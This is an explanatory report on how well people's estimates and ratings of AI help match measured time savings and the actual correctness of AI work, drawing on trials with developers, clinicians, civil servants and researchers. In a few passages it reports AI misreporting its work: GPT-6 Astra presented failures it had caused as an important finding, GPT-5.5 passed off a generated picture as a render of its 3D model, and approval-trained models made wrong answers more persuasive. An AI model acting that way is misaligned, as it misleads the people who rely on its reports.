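METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR thinks both figures understate how much AI helped. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without it, so the trial probably missed some of those who benefited most. The pay had also dropped from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Some were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks where it wasn't allowed.

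Holding tasks back from a trial can hide a large saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI makes no difference to eight of them but saves 96 minutes on each of the other two, which reduces the total time by 16%. If the developer keeps those two out of the trial, the trial will show no saving.

METR considers it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. Developers may no longer overestimate their savings by about 40 percentage points. If a returning developer reported a 20% saving from the newer tools, the second trial would be no reason to doubt it.

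### Forecasts for simple tasks

*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of task time with 1,237 American adults. One group of 401 read descriptions of 24 short tasks, such as finding spelling errors in a sentence or naming ten Olympic medallists, and predicted how long each would take alone and with help from either AI or another person. The other 836 people did some of the tasks, either alone or with GPT-4o, while a hidden timer ran.

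The forecasts for working alone were accurate to within three seconds on average, but tasks with AI took almost a minute longer than people had predicted. People expected AI to save 69 seconds per task, but overall, times with and without it did not differ significantly. AI saved 26 seconds on the harder tasks and no detectable time on the easier ones. On one logic problem, people expected AI to save more than two minutes, but it added nearly two, largely because they had to read a long and confusing reply.

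People who used AI did find the tasks easier. Their average effort rating was 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale.

In a companion paper, *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) timed each step separately. People predicted that a task would take 43 seconds with AI, but it took 86. Writing the request alone took 49 seconds, longer than the forecast for the whole task, and dealing with the reply took 38. On the easier tasks, AI made people about ten seconds slower.

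These experiments used laypeople, tasks that took a minute or two, and a model from 2024. Checking a steel connection takes much longer, so the time spent writing a request matters less and the time spent checking the answer matters more. The forecasters also didn't do the tasks themselves. The experiments therefore show that people on average expect too much from AI, but not how well an engineer can judge the time saved on work they have just finished.

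### Clinicians and their computer logs

An AI scribe records a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the clinical note. Medical record systems already log how long doctors spend on notes, so researchers can check the time savings doctors report without timing anyone by hand.

*Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (Adler-Milstein, DeMasi and colleagues, 2026) compared reported time savings with logged time for 252 physicians. In a survey about three months after they started using a scribe, 86.5% said it had reduced the time they spent on notes. Logs for the wider group of 310 physicians also showed that average time on notes fell 22%, from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled clinic hour.

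But the physicians who reported the biggest savings weren't reliably the ones who had saved the most time. According to the researchers' statistical model, a physician whose logged time hadn't changed had a 31% chance of saying that the scribe "significantly" reduced it, compared with 43% for one who had saved 20 minutes per clinic hour. A hospital could use such a survey to learn that notes were taking less time, but not to decide which doctors should keep their scribe licences.

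The scribe may not have caused the whole 22% saving. Physicians used it in 59% of visits, and the researchers estimate that each extra 10% of visits with the scribe saved about half a minute per clinic hour. At that rate, the scribe would account for 2.9 of the 4.9 minutes saved. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* includes a study of 3,442 physicians that shows why log data should be checked against a comparison group. Time per note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes for scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes for non-users, so the users' extra saving was 0.2 minutes, or 12 seconds.

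Reported and logged savings differed more in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*. The logs showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week, while most clinicians reported saving hours each week. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the logs covered only frequent users and the clinicians were describing work outside clinic hours.

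Random assignment gives a cleaner estimate of scribes' effect. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to neither. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reports that Nabla reduced time on notes by 9.5%, while Microsoft's DAX reduced it by 1.7%, which was not statistically significant. Microsoft had advertised an average saving of five minutes per visit.

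The physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, which may explain part of why doctors report larger time savings than the trials measured. If Nabla saved time only in the visits where physicians used it, it would have cut their time on those notes by about 30%. A doctor who reports a large saving may be thinking of those visits, while the trial averages over all visits.

The result also depends on which activity the researchers time. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that a scribe reduced documentation time by 69% in simulated visits but did not significantly shorten the visits. HealthDay's *AI scribe use modestly reduces clinical documentation time* (2026) describes a study of 8,581 clinicians in which the reduction in total time in the record system was about a sixth smaller than the reduction in documentation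 time. Becker's adds in *How much are AI scribes actually cutting down EHR time?* that time in the system outside working hours did not fall significantly.

### Civil servants and Copilot

The UK government has tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds a language model to programs such as Word and Outlook, on thousands of civil servants. Most of the resulting figures are self-reported. In the largest trial, 20,000 people reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day (Werner, 2025, *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains*). According to the government's own report, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), 82% would not want to go back to working without it.

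Other departments estimated smaller savings. The Department for Work and Pensions used a regression analysis to estimate a saving of 19 minutes a day in a trial with 3,549 participants, according to Markson (2026) in *Copilot trial*. The tax authority, HMRC, gave out 3,000 licences at random. Collab365's *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline* reports a saving of about 60 minutes a week after HMRC adjusted for uneven use and for bias in who answered its survey. Over a five-day week, that is about 12 minutes a day, less than half of the 26 minutes reported earlier. The departments do different work, but the adjustments may account for some of the gap.

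For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), staff at the UK's Department for Business and Trade kept a diary for one week, recording each use of Copilot, how long the task took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. If they didn't use Copilot's output, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the department counted all the time they spent as a loss. Someone who spent 20 minutes on slides and then threw them away would have a saving of −20 minutes.

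This rule accounts for wasted effort that a simpler survey would miss, but it may undervalue new tasks, some of which are worth doing. The diary showed small savings on most kinds of work and losses on scheduling and making images. The department found no evidence that the savings had made staff more productive, and colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement.

Only 32% of people returned a diary, and some of them entered minutes where the form asked for hours. To check for bias in the reports, the department also watched six people do assigned tasks with Copilot and five do them without it. Eleven people are too few to correct the estimates, which cover more than a dozen kinds of work.

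### When reports are about right, or too low

People don't always overestimate the time they save. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to build a simple web server as quickly as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot took 56% less time, but according to Lobentanzer they estimated their gain at about 35%. The task was small and self-contained, unlike the work in METR's trial.

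METR's developers and these programmers gave fairly similar estimates of the time they saved, 20% and 35%, although the developers lost time and the programmers saved more than half. People may tend to give a plausible, moderate figure whatever the tool did for them. Two studies aren't enough to establish this, but they are a reason not to divide every reported saving by some standard factor.

Other timed studies have found savings close to what people commonly report. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a realistic task and estimated that AI shortened it by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, found a median reduction in task time of 30.7% in an experiment with 151 people, nearly all professional developers. A reported saving of 20% was badly wrong in METR's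 first trial but would have been reasonable in either of these studies.

In a trial of design software, people's ratings broadly matched the measured times. For *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), Stewart, Anise and colleagues randomly gave half of 50 designers and 50 product managers access to Figma Make, which edits designs in response to written requests. Moderators started a timer for each of three tasks and stopped it when the finished design matched a reference picture. People with the tool took about 20% less time, averaged over the three tasks.

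| Group | Reduction in total time | Change in ease, on a seven-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Product managers | 35% | +1.42 |
| Designers | 17% | +0.07 |

The product managers saved more time and also found the work much easier. But designers finished the hardest task 26% faster without finding it significantly easier. Because ease is not an estimate of time saved, the trial shows only that people's impressions can agree in direction with measured time savings.

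The measured saving is also uncertain, because the four researchers, who all work for Figma, timed only tasks that people finished. Product managers were 38 percentage points more likely to finish the hardest task with the tool. The tool may have allowed slower people to finish, so that their long times counted only in the AI group. That would make the tool look less helpful than it was.

### Why people misjudge the time

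One common explanation is that people mistake less effort for less time. Adler-Milstein and colleagues suggest that a scribe may seem to save time because doctors no longer have to remember everything the patient said. In the experiment with 1,237 people, AI reduced effort even when it didn't reduce time. But the people who made the forecasts hadn't done the tasks, so they can't have been misled by how easy the work felt. They may have assumed that the work would be quick because they expected it to be easy. In the companion paper, people predicted the effort of working with AI almost exactly (1.76 on the scale, against an actual 1.74), but they predicted that the work would take only half as long as it did. A proper test of this explanation would have to vary the effort while keeping the time the same, which none of these studies did.

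People may also forget to count the time they spend writing requests, checking outputs and repairing them. A prediction of 43 seconds for a task that included 49 seconds of request-writing is hard to explain unless people left something out. Researchers have timed these steps but haven't shown that people overlook them. They could test this by asking half the forecasters to estimate each step separately and checking whether their totals were more accurate than the other half's.

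People may also choose tasks that suit AI and then judge it by those tasks. The developers who held back tasks from METR's second trial show that people do sort their work this way. This can't explain the slowdown in the first trial, because METR fixed the tasks before randomly assigning them. Developers could still do more within a task, and they wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI. METR found no clear evidence that this caused the slowdown. The developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks had a smaller slowdown than the others.

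Parallel work is a newer problem that affects measured time as well as estimates. Suppose an engineer spends 10 minutes giving instructions to an AI agent, 40 minutes on another job while it works, and 15 minutes checking the result. The task took 65 minutes from start to finish, which matters to a client waiting for the answer, but only 25 minutes of the engineer's attention, which matters to the firm paying for it. In METR's second trial, developers who worked this way found it hard to say how long a task had taken. This matters less for the first trial, in which developers spent only 4% of their time waiting for AI.

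Researchers have tested only one cause, inexperience, by random assignment. In the last experiment of *The efficiency-gain illusion*, people first did two tasks either with AI or alone, then chose how to do two easy ones. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for the others. They were also less likely to say that the easy tasks would be quicker alone, although on average those tasks were. A few minutes of practice with AI therefore made people's judgement worse. Months of it might help, but METR's developers lowered their estimate of the time saved only from 24% to 20% over the first trial.

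### Time saved and work done

Even an accurate figure for time saved doesn't show whether people get more done. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers. Those who had used AI for work in the previous week reported that it reduced their working time by 3.8% on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half reported almost no change. These workers also estimated their current output relative to a pre-AI level of 100. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008.

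The correlation alone doesn't prove Suh and Oh's conclusion that workers mostly take the time they save as leisure at work, though they may be right. Suppose two people become twice as fast at writing a weekly report. One writes the same report in half the time, saving 50% with an output of 100. The other spends the same time as before and writes two reports, saving nothing with an output of 200. They have gained equally, but the one who reports less time saved reports more output. A mixture of such people and others who gain nothing could easily produce a correlation near zero.

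Both answers were also self-reports, and random errors in them would weaken the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of time answers × reliability of output answers)

If the true correlation were 0.5 and each answer had a reliability of 0.2, the observed correlation would still be 0.1. Random error is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the observed correlation is as low as 0.008. Whatever the reason, the engineering firm shouldn't multiply its engineers' reported minutes by their hourly rate and count the result as profit, because it doesn't know what they would do with the time saved.

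Someone can also save time by making more mistakes. Lijo discusses an experiment in which management consultants did a task that researchers had chosen because AI handled it badly. Without AI, they took 37.7 minutes and 84.5% got the right answer. With GPT-4 and some advice on using it, they took 26.2 minutes and 60.0% were right. Lijo calculates how cheap a wrong answer would have to be for this to pay:

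break-even cost of an error = time saved / extra errors = 11.5 / 0.245 ≈ 47 minutes

If finding and correcting a wrong answer takes longer than 47 minutes, the consultants would have done better without AI. Correcting a connection design that a contractor has already started to build would take far longer than that.

The experiment by Borg and colleagues found no sign that developers who used AI saved time by making more work for the next developer. In the second half of the experiment, new developers working without AI extended the programs from the first half. They took about as long whether or not the original author had used AI.

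### Choosing a way to measure time

Random assignment is the best way to find out whether a tool caused a saving, but it is expensive and requires many tasks and people willing to work without AI. Lijo estimates that detecting a 10% effect with data as variable as METR's would take about 1,350 tasks, which means nearly ninety developers if each does as many tasks as those in METR's study.

Surveys can cover far more people and kinds of work than trials can. The Korean survey covered 156 kinds of task, each with at least thirty replies. *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* (Rogelberg, 2026) mentions a Danish study of 25,000 workers in 7,000 workplaces, which found that AI users became about 3% more productive. A trial of sixteen programmers could not show how small the effect is across a whole economy, where AI helps with only part of most people's week.

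| Method | Cost | Strength | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time diary | A few minutes of each person's time per task | Covers whatever people do in a normal week | The time without AI is still a guess, and many people don't reply |
| Computer logs | Low if the software already records time | Covers thousands of people for months | Misses work outside the program, and times may change for other reasons |
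| Timed subsample | An observer or recording for each session | Shows whether people's estimates are too high or low | Few people and tasks, and people may work differently when watched |
| Random assignment | High, since people do some of the work without AI | Separates the effect of AI from other causes | People refuse to take part, hold back tasks or leave them unfinished |

Some study designs reduce these problems but create others. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, so that more people agree to work without AI. It could also give everyone the same fixed tasks, which would stop people from holding back their own but would be less like their real work. Or it could have each person use AI for either all of their tasks or none of them. Nobody could then hold back particular tasks, but people would be even more likely to refuse to take part, and the study would need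 more participants to detect the same effect.

The firm could run a modest trial to check its engineers' estimates. As real questions arrive, an engineer forecasts the time for each, and a coin toss then decides whether they may use the model. Suppose the times have a standard deviation of 30 minutes and the firm wants an 80% chance of detecting a saving of 10 minutes. The number of questions it needs in each group is

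2 × 30² × 7.85 / 10² ≈ 141

where 7.85 is the standard multiplier for 80% power at the 5% significance level. The forecasts can reduce this number. If they correlate with actual times at 0.6, as METR's did, they explain 0.6² = 36% of the variation, so about 90 questions in each group would be enough. That is fifteen questions for each of the twelve engineers.

Each engineer should record how many minutes they spent on each question, leaving out time spent on other jobs. Colleagues should check the answers without knowing which ones involved the model, so the firm can see whether the faster answers contain more errors. At the end, the engineers should estimate how much time the model saved.

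If the experts estimate a saving of 25 minutes and the trial measures 10, the firm has good reason to discount later estimates. Because the measurement is uncertain, the true saving could be from about 3 to 17 minutes. The discount would apply only to that model and that kind of work.

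## Whether a high rating means correct and useful text

The firm's timed trial compares estimates of time saved with the time engineers actually save. Ratings of correctness and usefulness similarly need to be compared with what happens when somebody relies on the text. Researchers at Stanford University ran a large test of this kind on ideas for research projects. Experts rated the ideas, other researchers carried them out, and experts then rated the results.

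### Research ideas on paper

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 specialists in language processing to write one proposal each on new ways of prompting language models. For each proposal, a program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied another on the same topic. The program generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, only about 200 of them substantially different from one another, and selected those it ranked highest.

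The researchers took unusual care to blind reviewers to each proposal's source. Every proposal followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them all in one style. Si then checked that the human proposals had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell AI proposals from human ones were right 50% of the time. The AI proposals were still about 30% longer, and reviewers may have taken the extra length for thoroughness.

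Seventy-nine specialists scored the proposals from 1 to 10, spending about half an hour on each. The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. This lead remained whether the researchers treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), but that difference could be due to chance. The experts who wrote the human ideas probably didn't submit their best, since most thought of them on the spot.

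Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their excitement scores (0.85) and hardly at all with their feasibility scores (0.10), so an exciting idea lost very little for being hard to carry out. Reviewers also agreed little with one another. When the researchers split each idea's reviewers into two halves and used one half to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

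### The same ideas after a hundred hours of work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out one idea each. The researchers chose their preferred topics, and a random draw gave 19 of them a human idea and 24 an AI idea. Each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Fifty-eight specialists reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from.

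| Average score for the 43 ideas | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four criteria. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores on all four, but the evidence for this reversal is weak. The differences in final scores are significant on three criteria only if all 181 reviews are treated as independent, and reviews of the same project overlap. When each idea is counted once, none of the differences is significant.

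Luck probably explains part of the fall. The AI ideas that people carried out started above the average for all 49 AI ideas (6.00 against 5.48 for expected effectiveness), and the human ideas they carried out started slightly below the average for all human ideas (4.83 against 5.10). If these differences were pure chance, a second round of ratings would have narrowed the gap between AI and human ideas by about 0.8 points even without any experiments. But the AI ideas fell 1.8 points further than the human ideas, so chance of this kind accounts for less than half of the difference.

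Poor execution is an unlikely explanation. Reviewers found the two groups of projects about equally faithful to the original ideas and gave their code the same average score. The people who carried out the projects made about three changes per project in both groups. In six AI projects, they replaced an expensive human evaluation with an automatic one. Reviewers had liked one proposal partly because it included tests with native speakers of several languages, and a later reviewer criticised the finished project for using a language model as the judge instead. Leaving out all six projects did not change the conclusions.

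The reviewers' information had changed much more than the ideas had. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that a method would work, and one wrote that everything was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". After the experiments, nearly all reviewers discussed the results. They also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which the proposal reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

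An idea's score on paper barely predicted its score after someone tried it. Correlations on the four criteria ran from −0.32 to 0.17 for AI ideas and from −0.08 to 0.21 for human ideas. With so few ideas, the true correlations could all be zero. Some of this is noise, since reviewers who barely agree with each other can't predict much. But noise would only scramble the order of individual ideas, and wouldn't give the AI ideas a lead of more than a point on expected effectiveness that disappeared once somebody tried them. The reviewers seem to have shared a preference for the way the AI ideas looked on paper.

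The study covers one kind of research and a model from 2024, so it provides little evidence about the quality of ideas from current models. Its lesson for the firm is that a usefulness score is a forecast, much like a reviewer's guess that a method will work, whereas an engineer can check a load factor without building anything.

### Errors that professionals miss

Experts overlook some faults that are visible on the page. In 2025 Joshua Biro and colleagues measured how often this happens. According to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they gave twenty primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained known errors, and the physicians could edit every draft before "sending" it.

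epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the participants dealt with the errors inadequately, which is 65% to 75% of the panel. Between 35% and 45% of the erroneous drafts went out without a single edit. All but one physician sent at least one reply with an error in it, as Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* notes. Yet 75% of them considered the drafts safe, and 80% agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload. A survey alone would have given the tool a good report.

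The exercise was a simulation with only four errors, and professionals do better in some other settings. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of fifty AI drafts found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced.

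The same audit found six omissions. When the physicians wrote notes by hand, they left out the same items in 21 of 36 cases, so most of the missing details were probably unimportant. But omissions are harder to catch than invented details, because the reader has to think of what is missing. An engineer who reads a fluent answer about a steel connection may not notice that it doesn't mention corrosion.

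Using several readers helps if the firm doesn't just average their scores. Suppose each engineer has a 70% chance of missing a dangerous error, and their misses are independent. The chance that at least one of four engineers catches it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If one catches it and rates the answer 1 for correctness, while the other three rate it 4, the average is 3.25, which is above model B's overall average of 3.1. The firm should therefore read the explanation behind every low score, even when the average is high.

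### When one model's errors are harder to see

Missed errors would distort a comparison less if engineers missed the same share of them for both models. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found a reason to doubt that they do. They trained a model with a common method that rewards answers people approve of, then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. After the training, people approved of more answers, but the answers were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for reading-comprehension questions and 18 for programming problems.

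Those models are now old, but the problem could affect any comparison between a plain writer and a persuasive one. An invented example shows how it could mislead the firm.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a serious error | 20% | 30% |
| Share of those errors that engineers catch | 60% | 30% |
| Answers that engineers mark as seriously wrong | 12% | 9% |

Model B makes 50% more errors than model A but looks safer. Adding more engineers and questions would make this wrong result more precise without correcting it.

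A helpfulness score can also miss a fault that raters weren't asked about. In the study of replies to distressed people, lay readers found friend-style and therapist-style replies about equally helpful, as Chi and colleagues had predicted. But across nearly 9,000 replies, the friend-style ones agreed with the poster's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often. The lay readers noticed some differences in style, since they identified the model's role 48% of the time, against 33% for guessing.

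Replies with equal helpfulness scores therefore differed in what they did, though the difference was not necessarily harmful. Agreeing with someone who has been treated unfairly may be the right response. The raters were also judging replies to other people's posts, and nobody checked whether the posters felt better or worse afterward.

### How closely the judge looks

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a professional's and judge whether a client would accept it as at least as good. When the index came out in 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

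One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but made it with an image generator instead of from its 3D model of the room, which was malformed and had no surface textures. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to find this out, and one who looked only at the picture could reasonably have given it a high score.

The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the work. The researchers set its threshold so that its overall acceptance rate on four earlier models matched the human rate of about 3%, then tested it on two models it had never judged.

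| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

On the index's 240 projects, people accepted 15 of GPT-5.5's results and the automated judge accepted about 43. Even if the judge accepted all 15 that people did, at least about 28 of its acceptances were wrong by the human standard. The Center for AI Safety suggests that the judge failed because inspecting this work requires using professional software well, which AI agents still struggle to do.

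The threshold may be another cause. It matched the overall acceptance rate for the older models but didn't ensure that the judge accepted the same projects that people did. If the older models made cruder mistakes, a superficial inspection would have been enough to reject their work. A firm that checks its rating method against one generation of models has to check it again for the next.

The judge still ranked the models almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. It correctly ranked the two new models above the old ones but did not accurately measure how much better they were. Its ratings are therefore of some use to a firm choosing between models, but of very little use in deciding whether a model can replace a freelancer.

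### Epoch AI's grading of its own work

The research group Epoch AI graded models the way it would grade its staff. In October, six models did 11 tasks taken from Epoch's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that both met 65% of the requirements on average, and that Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

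Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were also close on Epoch's index of benchmark results, at 164 and 166 respectively, in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. In November, Epoch tested their successors and four other models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six, including the two that top the index, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

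A model can therefore lead the index and still do work that Epoch wouldn't accept from its staff. But October's round of hand grading had only 11 tasks, so a few that happened to suit one model could raise its average a lot. The results are good evidence about work like Epoch's but weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

Work that scores 65% can still need a lot of repair. If a piece of work has ten requirements, and the model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it meets all ten only about 1% of the time (0.65¹⁰). One missed requirement can also spoil the rest. In an October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, and a reader who checked only the write-up could have believed it.

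Epoch removed one task before the October grading because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates making the chart. Removing tasks that models can already do lowers the average score, but Epoch's decision to use the charts is better evidence that they are useful than a score would be.

### Stronger checks for the firm's survey

The firm can add four checks to its survey without waiting years for results.

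| Check | What it would reveal | What could mislead the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | How many serious mistakes engineers miss, and whether they miss more in one model's answers | The planted errors may be easier to find than real ones |
| Edits before use | What an engineer has to repair, and how serious it is | An unedited answer may be correct or merely unread |
| Actual adoption | Whether engineers choose to use the answers in their own work | Habit, convenience and pressure from managers also affect use |
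| A second rating after use | Whether the first rating predicted how the work turned out | The worst answers may never reach this stage |

**Planted errors** let the firm estimate how many real errors its engineers have missed. Suppose they catch a planted error in 6 of 20 readings, or 30%, and mark 9% of the real answers they read as seriously wrong. If the real errors are as hard to find as the planted ones, and the engineers raise no false alarms, the true share of seriously wrong answers is about

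9% / 0.30 = 30%

Software testers have long used the same method, which they call error seeding. The estimate is rough because it rests on only twenty readings, but it is still more informative than reporting 9%. The real catch rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%, which puts the share of wrong answers between 17% and 62%.

The firm should plant the same errors in both models' answers, keeping each model's own style, to see whether they are harder to spot in one style. It should tell the engineers in advance that some answers contain planted errors, and remove those answers before anyone can use them. The warning will probably make the engineers more careful, so they may catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary work.

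Edit counts are hard to interpret. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words in AI-written notes and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians, which may reflect differences among the physicians as much as differences among the notes. The software had recorded this measure for only 960 of the 7,545 notes.

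Counting words also treats all changes as equal, although correcting one load factor can matter far more than rewriting a clumsy introduction. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* sorted the edits from 200 consultations by subject. Clinicians most often changed clinical facts, such as orders for tests and procedures (40.0%) and symptoms (30.3%), and seldom changed style (7.2%). The firm could sort its edits by the levels of its correctness question, from small corrections to errors that could make a design unsafe.

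In a study described in Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*, 7% of the replies drafted by GPT-4 were judged unsafe if left unedited. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, which found that doctors may spend longer correcting a draft than they would have spent writing the reply themselves.

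Clinicians may use few AI-drafted replies even when raters score them highly. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. Raters often judged these replies as good as clinicians' own or better. When hospitals tried the drafts in practice, however, clinicians used few of them and edited nearly all of those before sending. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports, based on computer logs, that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts. Use rose from 12% to 20% after the health system improved its instructions to the model.

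A good draft may go unused because nobody replies to the message. The New York system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response. If the firm's software drafts answers to 100 questions, and engineers reply to only 20 of them and use the draft for ten, they have used 10% of all drafts but 50% of the drafts for questions they answered. The firm should report both figures. It also shouldn't treat the use of a draft as proof that it is correct, since Biro's physicians "sent" many drafts with errors.

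**A second rating** comes closest to what Si and colleagues did. Once a colleague has checked the finished design, the engineer who used an answer scores its correctness and usefulness again, without looking up the first scores. A lower usefulness score would mean that the answer had seemed more useful than it turned out to be. If model B's scores fall much further than model A's, the firm has a reason to reconsider its choice, even if B's scores are still slightly higher.

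The firm should choose the answers for this check at random. If it follows up only the answers that engineers chose to use, it can't find out whether the engineers were right to reject the others. Engineers can test a rejected answer by using it in a practice design that nobody will build.

A study that scores each answer twice should compare the two scores, not just the final averages, because this removes initial differences, such as some questions being harder than others. Si and colleagues' 43 projects were enough to show clear differences in how far scores fell, but too few to settle which group of ideas was better in the end.
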